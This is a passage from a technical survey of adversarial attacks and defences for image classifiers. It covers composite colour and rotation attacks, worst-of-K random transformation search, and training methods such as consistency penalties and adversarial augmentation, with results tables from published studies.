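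The attack handles one change at a time. It takes ten steps of projected gradient descent on a single setting, such as the angle, from a random start within the permitted range, and then passes the altered image on to the next change. Tuning the settings in turn worked better than tuning them jointly. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, using the five changes without the pixel perturbation, tuning in turn made the network misclassify 53.6% of the images it had first classified correctly, compared with 30.9% for joint tuning.

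The order matters even for simple arithmetic. Adding 0.2 to a pixel of 0.5 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, while multiplying first gives 0.85. Six changes can follow one another in 720 orders, too many to try on every image, so the attack learns an order by gradients too:

1. It keeps a square table of weights, with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each kind of change.
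2. It builds a blended image in which every position applies all the changes at once, mixed according to the weights in its row.
3. It computes how the loss on the blended image depends on each weight and raises the weights that increase the loss.
4. It rescales the table until every row and column adds up to 1, then reads off an order that uses each change once.

The attack repeats this process at most five times and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Applying the five colour and rotation changes in a random order reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 59.7%, while the learned order reduced it to 44.2%.

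A simpler test on ImageNet compared two-step attacks. Against a network trained on pixel-bounded perturbations, a contrast change followed by a pixel perturbation succeeded on 58.2% of images, and the reverse order on 48.8%. Applying the pixel perturbation last also worked better with the other four changes, by 3 to 8 percentage points. This makes sense because a pixel perturbation applied last is fitted to the final image, whereas a later rotation or colour change disturbs it.

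Combining the changes makes the attack much more effective. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the composite attack succeeded on 53.6% of the images. The success rates of the five single changes sum to 28.7%, so changes applied one at a time could fool the network on at most that share of the images. At least 24.9% of the images were therefore misclassified only when the attack combined changes.

### Training on composite attacks

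The companion method, generalized adversarial training, uses the composite attack to generate training images. It starts from a network that already resists pixel-bounded perturbations, because training from scratch proved unstable. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images that three versions of ResNet-50 classified correctly.

| Attack | Standard training | Pixel-bounded adversarial training | Composite training |
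| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 | 51.0 |
| Saturation | 72.5 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| Rotation | 68.2 | 51.0 | 56.5 |
| Brightness | 69.2 | 53.6 | 57.7 |
| Contrast | 71.8 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| Pixel perturbation | 0.0 | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| All but the pixel perturbation | 20.6 | 9.0 | 38.9 |
| All six | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

Composite training nearly doubles accuracy under the five colour and rotation changes, from 20.6% to 38.9%. It leaves clean accuracy 16 points lower, though the network had already lost most of that in its pixel-bounded training, and it lowers accuracy under pixel perturbations alone by 8 points. The standard network still classifies more images correctly than the composite one under rotation and under any single colour change except hue. Composite training is therefore worth using only if an attacker is likely to combine changes or add a pixel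 perturbation. It still protects poorly against an attacker who does both, with an accuracy of 11.8%.

In the middle column, pixel-bounded training does worse than no special training (9.0% against 20.6%). Hue does the most damage of the five colour and rotation changes in every column, partly because the attack may use the whole colour wheel but only modest changes in the other four.

Gradient-tuned attacks seem necessary to the method. On CIFAR-10, Hsiung and colleagues altered the training images with random settings in a random order, then ran ordinary adversarial training on them. The best network trained this way scored 47.5% under the five combined changes, compared with 67.8% for training on the composite attack itself.

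### Evolving a longer sequence

The composite attack uses each change once. In *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) let changes repeat, with up to eight steps in total, and divided the permitted range among the repeats. For example, two rotations may turn the image by 5 degrees each, instead of one rotation turning it by 10.

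An evolutionary algorithm searches for effective sequences of transformations. It starts with 20 random sequences. In each of 20 rounds, it crosses and mutates them, then keeps those that best combine low accuracy with a small overall change to the image. It also tries replacing single steps in a promising sequence. For CIFAR-10, it found the sequence rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation and brightness. Sun and colleagues ran the search on one network and reused the result on others. ResNet-18's accuracy was 33.6% under this fixed sequence and 51.6% under the five-step composite. When both attacks could also reorder their steps, accuracy was 15.7% and 27.6%, respectively.

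The comparison gave the composite attack only two gradient steps per change, instead of the ten in the original work, so the gap might shrink if both attacks ran for more steps. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to restarts, because each repeat begins from a new random setting and gives the search another chance to escape a poor local maximum. Their own check supports this only weakly, since splitting a rotation into three lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 60.3%, far less than the gains from the full sequences. They also concede that repeats can push an image slightly outside the original limits, because the second change acts on an already altered image.

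### Are gradients more useful for colour?

Gradient search failed for rotations and shifts, but ReColorAdv and the composite attack both depend on it. The formulas suggest that one reason it works better for colour is that colour changes alter the image steadily until pixel values reach 0 or 1. Raising brightness adds the same amount to every value, and raising contrast increases each value in proportion to itself, whereas a rotation can turn a pixel in a striped area from black to white and back within a few degrees. ReColorAdv also has thousands of settings, so a search that can't improve one can usually improve another.

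Hsiung and colleagues found that their gradient search, with five random starts of ten steps each, beat a grid search over the same five settings and needed much less computation. A grid with ten values per setting needs 100,000 versions of each image, whereas the gradient search needs about 250 steps. This is good evidence for using gradients to tune several settings, but weaker evidence about colour in particular, because one of the five settings was rotation, though limited to 10 degrees.

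In *Beyond Lp Norms*, however, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang had very little success using gradients to find attacks with 24 kinds of change, including blur, brightness and weather effects. For one ImageNet photograph, they plotted the loss against the strength of a contrast adjustment and found it about as uneven as for geometric changes. They switched to worst-of-K with 50 draws, which cut a network's accuracy from 68.4% to an average of 21.4% across the 24 attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi report a further difficulty with hue, which is that the conversion from RGB to hue, saturation and value has abrupt jumps in its derivative, so they had to substitute a smoother approximation. Gradients therefore clearly work for a flexible recolouring function, but for a single contrast or hue setting a tester would be wise to try random draws as well.

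### When a new colour means a new label

All of these accuracy figures rely on the assumption that a recoloured image keeps its label. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10, where none of the ten categories depends on colour. It is less safe for ImageNet, which has a category for Granny Smith, a green apple, and few people would use that name for a red one. The composite attack allows every hue on ImageNet, so some of the 25 points that the standard network loses to hue shifts may come from images whose correct label changed with their colour.

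The definition that Fazlija and colleagues propose requires that most people would still give the image the same label, and separately that they not notice the change. An image can meet one condition and fail the other. People would still label a purple dog as a dog, even though the colour is obviously fake. A green banana turned yellow looks natural but is no longer unripe. The volunteers in their study rated only whether an image looked modified, so the ratings don't show how often the colour attacks changed the label.

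Whether a colour shift is harmless depends on what the classifier is for. Rotating the hue by a third of the colour wheel turns a red traffic light green. This should not affect a program that only has to find traffic lights, but it should affect one that decides whether to brake. In some stained tissue samples, brown marks the cells that contain a certain protein and blue marks the rest, so a large hue shift can reverse the finding. Stains vary slightly in shade between laboratories, so a fair test of such a classifier would cover that variation but stop well short of turning brown into blue.

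## How choosing the worst of K random transformations changes an attack

An attacker who rotates or shifts an image can do a lot of damage with a handful of random tries. The worst-of-K attack has three steps:

1. Draw K settings, such as an angle and two shifts, at random from the transformation set.
2. Apply each setting to the original image and run the network once on each of the K results.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss.

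With K = 1, the attack has only one transformation to choose from, so it amounts to random augmentation, as Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) note in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. As K grows, the draws cover the set of allowed transformations more densely and the attack approaches exhaustive search. The attacker can submit all K images at once because no draw depends on the model's output for an earlier one.

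An attacker who sees only labels can't compute the loss, but can look for any version that the network misclassifies. This occasionally gives a different result from keeping the version with the highest loss. For example, if the network gives the correct label a probability of 40% on one version and every other label less, it classifies that version correctly, with a loss of 0.92. If it gives the correct label 45% and a wrong label 50% on another version, it misclassifies that one, but the loss is only 0.80. The formulas below count an image as fooled if the network misclassifies any of the K versions.

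### How many draws it takes

Suppose the attacker wants a setting from the most damaging fraction q of the set. One random draw misses that fraction with probability 1 − q, and K independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)^K, so

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − q)^K

Ten random draws have a 65% chance of including at least one setting from the worst tenth of the set, and 59 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst twentieth. These probabilities are the same however many settings the set contains.

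Random draws find common failures quickly but are an inefficient way to find rare ones, such as a failure at a single setting. An attacker needs about 2,320 random draws for a 95% chance of hitting a given cell in Engstrom and colleagues' 775-cell grid, three times as many as it takes to test every cell. With 775 random draws, the chance is only 63%, because many draws repeat a cell.

Rare failures also get harder to hit as the number of parameters grows. Suppose an image fails only when every parameter falls within a window covering a tenth of its range. With one parameter, an attacker needs 29 random draws for a 95% chance of hitting the failure. With three parameters the attacker needs about 3,000 draws, and with five about 300,000.

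For rotation alone, a modest K does nearly as well as a grid. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) used a worst-of-100 attack with rotations of up to 30 degrees, which left accuracies of 73% on MNIST, 26% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues' grid of 31 angles left 71%, 25% and 45%. The networks differ, so the match is only rough, but it is consistent with the formula, which gives a 97% chance that at least one of 100 draws falls in any given two-degree window.

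### Why failures must cluster in particular images

Let p_i be the share of transformations on which the network misclassifies image i. The image survives K draws with probability (1 − p_i)^K, so over the whole test set

accuracy under worst-of-K = average over images of (1 − p_i)^K

At K = 1, worst-of-K accuracy is the average-case accuracy, which was 60.9% for the standard CIFAR-10 network. At K = 10, Engstrom and colleagues measured 20.1%. If every image failed equally often, on 39.1% of draws, accuracy at K = 10 would be 0.609 to the power of 10, or 0.7%. On ImageNet the measured figure was 47.8%, while the same calculation gives 1%.

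So some images must fail on a large share of transformations and others on very few. For example, if half the CIFAR-10 images failed on 9% of transformations and the other half on 69%, the average-case accuracy would be 61% and the worst-of-10 accuracy 19.5%, close to the real figures. The true failure rates surely vary more smoothly, but they must still differ widely between images to explain both accuracies.

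This is also why accuracy on a single random draw doesn't determine worst-of-K accuracy. If accuracy on one draw is 60.9%, worst-of-10 accuracy can be anywhere from 0.7%, if all images fail equally often, to 60.9%, if 39.1% of the images always fail and the rest never do. The standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks are less than three percentage points apart on one draw, but the ImageNet network's worst-of-10 accuracy is more than twice the CIFAR-10 network's.

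The same mathematics applies to language models that try a problem many times. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially for any one maths problem, but the average over problems falls much more slowly, as a power law, because some problems have a tiny success rate per attempt. For an attacker, images with a tiny p_i play the same role as those hard problems. They keep worst-of-K accuracy above its limit long after the attack has succeeded on easier images.

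### Ten draws against gradients and the grid

The table compares the attacks on seven of Engstrom and colleagues' networks, within the same limits on rotations and shifts as before. "Pixel-trained" networks were adversarially trained against pixel-bounded perturbations. The "equal failure" column gives the accuracy that would remain after ten draws if every image failed equally often. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

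| Network | One draw | Ten draws, equal failure | Ten draws, measured | Gradient, 200 steps | Grid of 775 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, standard | 94.2 | 55.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 88.0 | 27.9 | 51.2 | 81.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 60.9 | 0.7 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, no random crops | 54.6 | 0.2 | 15.0 | 52.3 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 58.3 | 0.5 | 19.4 | 33.2 | 6.0 |
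| ImageNet, standard | 63.4 | 1.0 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, no random crops | 59.1 | 0.5 | 35.5 | 55.9 | 16.5 |

The worst of ten random draws lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on every network. The gap was smallest on the standard MNIST network, at 6.5 percentage points, and ranged from 14 to 43 points on the other six.

On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the worst of ten random draws causes 81% of the accuracy loss that the grid search causes, with about 1% of the queries. The share is 63% on ImageNet and only 35% on MNIST, where many digits are misclassified at only a few settings.

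A small K can even rank networks in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, the standard network looks slightly more robust than the pixel-trained one under one draw and under ten, but under the grid it scores 2.8%, while the pixel-trained network scores 6.0%. Both scores are so low that the difference is not a good reason to choose either network.

Besides its size, the grid has the advantage of including the end points of every range, so 16 of its 25 shift combinations set at least one shift to its limit, which a uniform random draw practically never does. If large transformations fool the network more often, the grid will find more errors than 775 random draws. An attacker can correct for this by drawing extreme settings more often. Li and colleagues, for instance, supplement their plain random attack with Random+, which draws settings from a different distribution. The formulas still hold, but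 p_i then means the failure rate under the new distribution.

### Learning from earlier draws

Worst-of-K doesn't use the results of earlier tries to choose later ones. Volpi and Murino (2019) measured how much this weakens the attack in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*. They looked for the sequence of three colour and contrast changes that most reduced accuracy on 1,000 MNIST digits, out of about 9.4 million possible sequences. The worst of 10,000 random sequences reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 16.0%, averaged over six networks. An evolutionary search, which recombines the most damaging sequences found so far, reduced it to 12.2% with 1,000 trials.

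After about 310 trials, the evolutionary search had found a sequence more damaging than 99.9% of random ones. By the formula above, 310 random draws would have only a 27% chance of including one as damaging. The advantage probably depends on having several steps to recombine, which an attack that only chooses a rotation angle doesn't have.

Volpi and Murino applied one sequence to all the digits, whereas worst-of-K chooses a sequence separately for each image. Given the same draws, choosing separately never gives higher accuracy and can give lower accuracy, because a sequence that fools the network on a 4 may not fool it on a 7.

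### Rules between the average and the worst

The average loss over K draws weights every transformation equally, however damaging, while the maximum depends only on the worst one. Researchers have proposed several compromises, mostly as training objectives. They can be compared on an example image with ten draws, whose losses are 0.1 (four times), 0.2 (twice), 0.3, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0.

| Rule | What it measures | Result |
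| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | mean of all ten losses | 0.61 |
| Exponential weights, t = 1 | mean weighted towards high losses | 2.01 |
| Worst share, one fifth | mean of the two highest losses | 2.25 |
| Probabilistic, one fifth | lowest level that at most two losses exceed | 0.50 |
| Worst-of-10 | highest loss | 3.00 |

**Exponential weights.** The weight of draw j, with loss L_j, is

w_j = exp(t · L_j) / sum over all draws k of exp(t · L_k)

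At t = 0 all draws count equally, and as t grows, more of the weight goes to the draw with the highest loss. In the example, with t = 1, the draw with a loss of 3.0 gets 58% of the weight. *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) derives the formula by finding the weights that maximise the weighted loss minus λ times a penalty for departing from equal weights (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Setting the derivative to zero gives the weights above, with t = 1/λ.

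Putting those weights back into the penalised loss gives (1/t) · log(average of exp(t · L)). *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) studies this kind of loss across training examples, rather than across versions of one image, and shows that it runs from the average loss at t = 0 to the maximum loss as t goes to infinity. But choosing t is hard. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, point out that t has no clear relation to how robust the trained model will be, and that large values make the gradients unstable.

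The sign of the exponent needs checking in each paper because it depends on how L is defined. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, use a minus sign because their selection minimises L. They also show that any such weighting makes the selected transformations less varied than uniform random draws.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) draws images from a distribution that favours high losses by a factor of exp(c · L), where L is the ordinary classification loss. It then weights each image by exp(−c · L), so the most damaging images count least. Because the two factors cancel, the method is closer to training on the average case than on the worst case, despite its name. In the limit of many draws, it minimises the average loss over plain Gaussian noise.

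**Worst share.** This rule averages the highest losses, those in the top share ρ. Finance uses it under the name conditional value at risk. Robey and colleagues compute it without sorting, as the minimum over α of

α + (average of max(L − α, 0)) / ρ

The best α is a level that a fraction ρ of the losses exceed. With ρ = 0.2 in the example, α = 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.35/0.2 = 2.25, which matches the table.

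**Probabilistic robustness.** Robey and colleagues count an image as correct if the network misclassifies it on at most a share ρ of the transformations. For losses, the equivalent measure is the lowest level that at most a share ρ of them exceed. In the example this is 0.50, which is below the average because the measure doesn't depend on how large the worst fifth of the losses are. It is also hard to optimise directly, so Robey and colleagues train with the worst-share average, which is never lower.

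The methods differ more in the computation they need after the forward passes than in the number of forward passes. Training on the average needs only one fresh draw per image at each step, since the draws average out over many steps. Worst-of-10 needs ten forward passes but only one backward pass, and Engstrom and colleagues put its training time at about six times normal. Exponential weighting needs backward passes for all ten draws, while training on the worst fifth needs them for only two. Robey and colleagues' algorithm also redraws its samples several times per step to find α, though they report that it needs considerably less computation than adversarial training.

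A small ρ requires many draws. If a tester sets ρ at 1%, takes 100 draws per image and allows one error, an image that fails on 2% of all transformations would still pass 40% of the time.

Probabilistic robustness doesn't imply robustness to an attacker who can search. Robey and colleagues tested random pixel noise bounded by 8/255 on CIFAR-10, rather than rotations. Their network classified 88.6% of images correctly on at least 99% of the noise draws, compared with 82.3% for a network trained against PGD. Under a PGD attack, their network's accuracy was 0.7%, while the PGD-trained network's was 47.1%. For rotations, the formula for K draws shows a similar gap that grows with K. An image that fails on exactly 1% of settings survives ten random draws 90% of the time, but 300 draws only 5% of the time.

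Training for probabilistic robustness may not be the best way to get it. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models and found that adversarial training usually produced more probabilistic robustness than methods designed for it, although those methods kept higher clean accuracy. These comparisons also used pixel noise, so they don't show whether the same is true for rotations and colour changes.

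### More draws or a wider set

Increasing K can strengthen an attack without changing any p_i, whereas widening the transformation set can change the p_i themselves. As K rises, expected accuracy can only fall, and it levels off at the share of images that have practically no failures in the set. Using a finer grid has a similar limit. When Yang and colleagues replaced their 775-point grid with a 7,500-point grid in some of their experiments, accuracy fell only slightly.

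Widening the set of transformations changes both the p_i and the claim being tested. A network that withstands every rotation up to 30 degrees may fail at 35, but that failure would not contradict the original claim. A wide enough range also produces images that a person would label differently, such as when a rotation turns a 6 into a 9.

With K fixed, widening the set of transformations can weaken the attack. Engstrom and colleagues also trained networks on a larger range, with rotations up to 40 degrees and, on the small images, shifts up to 4 pixels. Only 42% of random draws from that range fall within the original limits of 30 degrees and 3 pixels. If a network misclassifies an image under a tenth of the transformations in the original set and under none outside it, ten random draws from the original set will fool the network 65% of the time, compared with 35% for ten draws from the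 wider set.

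## Training on transformed images

The obvious remedy for a network that fails on rotated images is to train it on rotated images. How well this works depends on how the rotations are chosen and on whether the training also penalises the network for changing its prediction when an image is rotated.

### The objectives side by side

All the methods minimise an average over the labelled training images. In the table, f(x) is the network's output for image x, t₁ to t_K are random draws from the transformation set, and t* is the worst of those K draws. The consistency penalty D measures how far apart two outputs are, and λ is its weight.

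| Training | Quantity averaged over the training images |
| --- | --- |
| Random | L(θ, t₁(x), y) |
| Worst-of-K | L(θ, t*(x), y) |
| Random with penalty | L(θ, t₁(x), y) + λ · D( f(t₁(x)), f(x) ) |
| Worst-of-K with penalty | L(θ, t*(x), y) + λ · D( f(t*(x)), f(x) ) |

Yang and colleagues tried two versions of D. One is the squared distance between the network's raw scores for the two images, before it converts them to probabilities. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. This is the sum over all labels of p · log(p/q), where p is the probability for the transformed image and q is the probability for the original. Suppose a network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% on an upright photograph of a cat, but 60% and 40% on a rotated copy. It classifies both correctly, but the penalty is still 0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

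The penalty does not use the correct label, so it would be zero for a network that gave "cat" 30% on both copies and split the rest the same way. It makes the two outputs more alike, while the classification loss moves them towards the correct label.

Some of Yang and colleagues' runs compute the classification loss on the original image or on both copies, and some define the "worst" draw as the one with the largest penalty rather than the largest loss. Plain adversarial training is a special case in which the classification loss is computed on the original image, the penalty is the rise in loss from that image to its worst version, and λ is 1. The original's loss then cancels, leaving only the worst version's loss.

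### Random draws and the worst of ten

Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on random transformations and on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, using the same limits as their attack. The table below gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, with all test transformations kept within those limits. The last row is for training on a wider range, with rotations of up to 40 degrees.

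| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, one draw | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, one draw | ImageNet, grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| Random | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 91.0 | 92.1 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 50.2 |

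On CIFAR-10, a network trained on randomly transformed images classifies 90.9% of such images correctly, slightly more than its accuracy on unaltered images. But for about four images in ten, a grid search still finds a transformation that the network misclassifies. Compared with training on single random draws, worst-of-10 training raises accuracy by only 1.4 points on a single random transformation but by 10.3 points under the grid search, as one would expect from a method that concentrates on each image's rarer failures. On MNIST, training on random draws alone raises accuracy under the grid search from 26.0% to 95.8%, and worst-of-10 training raises it to 97.3%.

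Rarer failures are also harder to find, so a network trained this way needs more thorough testing than an ordinary one. Testing ten random draws per image would give the randomly augmented CIFAR-10 network an accuracy of 79.9%, 21 points above its accuracy under the grid test.

The ImageNet result for random draws is strange. Random augmentation lowered clean accuracy by ten points and raised accuracy under the grid by only 1.5, whereas worst-of-10 training over the same range left clean accuracy unchanged and raised grid accuracy by 21. When the attacker could only shift the image, the randomly augmented network scored 45.7%, far below the standard network's 60.4%, even though its training had included shifts of that size. Its score was close to the 45.2% of the network trained without the usual random crops. Harder examples may explain the whole gap between random and worst-of-10 training,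 but the random run may also have dropped those crops while the worst-of-10 run kept them, in which case part of the gap is unrelated to K. Random augmentation did help on ImageNet when the pictures sat on a larger black canvas, raising grid accuracy from 15.4% to 28.5%.

Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long as normal training. Using the full grid would multiply the training time by roughly the number of grid points, so Engstrom and colleagues used ten draws instead.

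### Penalising inconsistent answers

Yang and colleagues used the same 775-point grid to test networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The penalised rows below use the Kullback–Leibler version, and each figure is a percentage averaged over five training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, clean | SVHN, grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
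| Standard | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Random | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Random with penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |
| Gradient search with penalty | 90.0 | 78.9 | 96.1 | 92.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty adds 15 points to random training and 6 to worst-of-10 training. Random training with the penalty therefore does slightly better than worst-of-10 training without it, and uses a fraction of the computation. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, a squared-distance penalty raised the grid accuracy of one worst-of-10 variant from 35.9% to 49.3%.

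These comparisons slightly overstate the penalty's benefit, because Yang and colleagues chose λ by grid accuracy on the test images. But a wide range of λ values beat training without the penalty, so this choice can't explain most of the gain. The penalised networks also didn't simply learn the grid points. Under the finer grid of 7,500 settings, a penalised CIFAR-10 network lost 1.3 points of accuracy and an unpenalised one lost 2.1.

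Accuracy gains level off as the number of draws, K, increases. With the penalty, CIFAR-10 grid accuracy was 73.4% at K = 1, 77.3% at K = 10 and 77.5% at K = 20. Yang and colleagues say K = 20 takes about three times the training time, but they don't make the baseline clear. Judging by the number of passes, twenty draws need roughly twice as much computation as ten.

The last row of the table is surprising because gradient search is nearly useless as an attack on these networks. Training for that row used five gradient steps in the angle and shifts from a random start. Without a penalty, the resulting CIFAR-10 network scored 69.7% under the grid attack, close to the 71.2% from worst-of-10 training. It scored 89.9% under a gradient attack, so testing it only with gradient search would have overestimated its robustness by about 20 points. Training evidently doesn't have to find the worst transformation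 of each image, and may only need to include, often enough, some version that the network classifies wrongly or inconsistently.

In unpenalised worst-of-10 training on CIFAR-10, including the unaltered images in the loss as well raised clean accuracy from 91.8% to 93.4% but lowered grid accuracy from 71.2% to 68.1%.

### Networks built to handle rotation

A network can also be designed to give consistent predictions. In an equivariant network, transforming the input transforms the internal features in a matching way, so later layers can recognise the same pattern in any orientation the design covers. Yang and colleagues tested G-ResNet44, which is equivariant to quarter turns, shifts and mirror reflections.

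With ordinary training, G-ResNet44 scored 16.9% under the CIFAR-10 grid. This is unsurprising, since its design covers rotations of 90 degrees, which doesn't guarantee robustness to rotations of 20 degrees. Adding random rotations to its training raised the score to 71.6%, compared with 58.3% for an ordinary network trained on random rotations and shifts. The ordinary network with the penalty on random draws reached 73.5%, and on SVHN it scored 90.7%, compared with 84.9% for G-ResNet44.

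Yang and colleagues conclude that penalised training matches or beats specialised designs. This seems right for SVHN, but I would be more cautious about CIFAR-10 when comparing the two networks overall, because G-ResNet44 had a clean accuracy of 93.1%, against 89.3% for the network trained with the penalty. They also left open whether an equivariant network trained with the penalty would do better than either.

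A different design reverses the transformation before classifying the image. In Yang and colleagues' two-stage version, one network predicts the rotation and shift, and a second classifies the corrected image. It scored 83% to 84% under the CIFAR-10 grid, higher than any penalised network, but that test subtracted the predicted rotation from the attacker's true one and applied the remainder to the clean original, which a real defender doesn't have. When the system rotated the attacked image back, and so lost content at the edges a second time, accuracy was 43% to 45%.

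### Whether robustness must cost clean accuracy

Researchers have constructed examples in which any classifier that resists pixel-bounded perturbations must lose clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. Yang and colleagues prove that rotations and shifts need not have this cost. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

1. Every image belongs to exactly one transformation set, so the sets don't overlap.
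2. All versions of an image within a set have the same probability of each label.
3. The network can represent every classifier that gives a constant output within each set.
4. The training has unlimited data and finds the true minimum of its objective.

Suppose a digit appears at three equally common angles, and a classifier's expected losses at those angles are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Its average loss is 0.3 and its worst is 0.6. The label probabilities are the same at all three angles, so the output that gives a loss of 0.1 at the first would also give 0.1 at the other two. Using that output at all three angles lowers both the average and the worst loss to 0.1.

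Doing this for every set gives a classifier whose clean loss and worst-case loss both equal the lowest possible clean loss. Since no classifier's worst-case loss can be below its clean loss, any classifier that minimises the worst-case loss must also minimise the clean loss. Yang and colleagues add that, conversely, if the data include every version in each set and the loss meets a further technical condition, every classifier with the lowest clean loss gives the same output for every version in a set.

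The first assumption is the most delicate. If each image's set contained all rotations up to 30 degrees from that image, the sets would overlap, since an upright digit and one tilted by 40 degrees both have a version at 20 degrees. A classifier that gave the same label to every image within a set would then have to give a 6 and a 9 the same label, because a chain of overlapping sets links them. In the theorem, a set instead contains the versions that occur in the data, such as a 6 leaning by up to 15 degrees either way. Training then searches 30 degrees in both directions, because a given image's position in its set is unknown. The theorem also assumes that the pixels uniquely determine the underlying picture, which interpolation and lost corners violate to some extent.

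On SVHN, where house numbers often lean in the photographs, the penalised networks had slightly higher clean accuracy than the standard one. On CIFAR-10, their clean accuracy was 1.7 to 2.8 points lower. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to unlimited data, but practitioners should still expect a small loss on datasets like CIFAR-10.

### Mixtures of augmentations for blur, colour and weather

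Nobody can list all the parameters of bad weather, as they can the three parameters of a rotation attack. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) note in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* that networks also tend to memorise the corruptions they were trained on and fail on new ones. Networks are therefore usually tested on corruptions that weren't used in training, and the results are averaged. CIFAR-10-C, for example, applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images.

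AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2019, passes copies of an image through several short random chains of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels. It averages the results with random weights, then blends that average with the original. For each training image, it makes two such mixtures and penalises disagreement between the network's outputs on the original and the two mixtures. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of each output from the mean of all three.

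AugMax, from 2021, keeps AugMix's random operations for variety but makes the mixtures harder by choosing the mixing weights with gradient steps that raise the loss. If the copy with fewer colours confuses the network more than the rotated copy does, it gets more weight in the mixture. AugMax also changed the network's normalisation layers, so its improvement over AugMix doesn't measure the effect of harder mixtures alone.

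Calian and colleagues generate hard images without a list of operations. Their method, AdversarialAugment, passes each image through a network that someone has already trained to reproduce, compress or sharpen pictures. With small changes to its weights, such a network outputs slightly damaged pictures, with shifted colours or lost detail. The method looks for the most harmful changes:

maximise L(θ, c(x; φ + δ), y) over δ, with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ν · ‖φ_i‖ for every layer i

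Here c is the image network, φ its original weights and δ the change. For CIFAR-10, Calian and colleagues found that ν = 0.015, a change of at most 1.5% in the size of any layer's weights, damaged images in varied ways without destroying their content. The search uses projected gradient ascent, then scales back any change that makes the image too unlike the original.

Combined with earlier methods, AdversarialAugment had an average error of 7.83% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 10.90% for AugMix and 8.11% for DeepAugment, which distorts the weights of two image networks by hand-written random rules. Even with help from earlier methods, AdversarialAugment's adversarial search improved on DeepAugment by only 0.28 points. Training on hard examples of an unsuitable kind gave much worse results. Perceptual Adversarial Training, which is designed to resist attacks on individual pixels, had an error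 of 23.51%.

In the same paper, Calian and colleagues show that training on random distortions and training on the worst ones can both reach zero expected error as the data grow. This theoretical result applies to two-class problems with a perfect classifier among the candidates, and it assumes that the random distortions cover every corruption that will occur in use and never change a label. Any advantage of the adversarial search must therefore come from limited data or imperfect coverage.

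### Learning the variation from photographs

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, learn the transformation from images. They collect two sets of unlabelled pictures, such as traffic signs in clear weather and traffic signs in snow. The same sign need not appear in both. An image-generating network called MUNIT learns to separate what a picture shows from the conditions in which it was taken. This gives a function G(x, δ) that redraws picture x under conditions described by δ, a list of two to eight numbers. Different values of δ give different snowfalls on the same sign.

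The classifier then trains on both the original and the redrawn images. The δ for the redrawn images can be chosen in three ways: at random, by drawing K values and keeping the worst, or by following the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly under the new conditions. The traffic signs come from GTSRB, a German collection, and CURE-TSR, which mixes real and simulated scenes.

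| Change in conditions | Standard | Random | Worst-of-K | Gradient search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, brighter | 30.5 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| SVHN, more contrast | 55.9 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB, brighter | 40.3 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB, more contrast | 44.5 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
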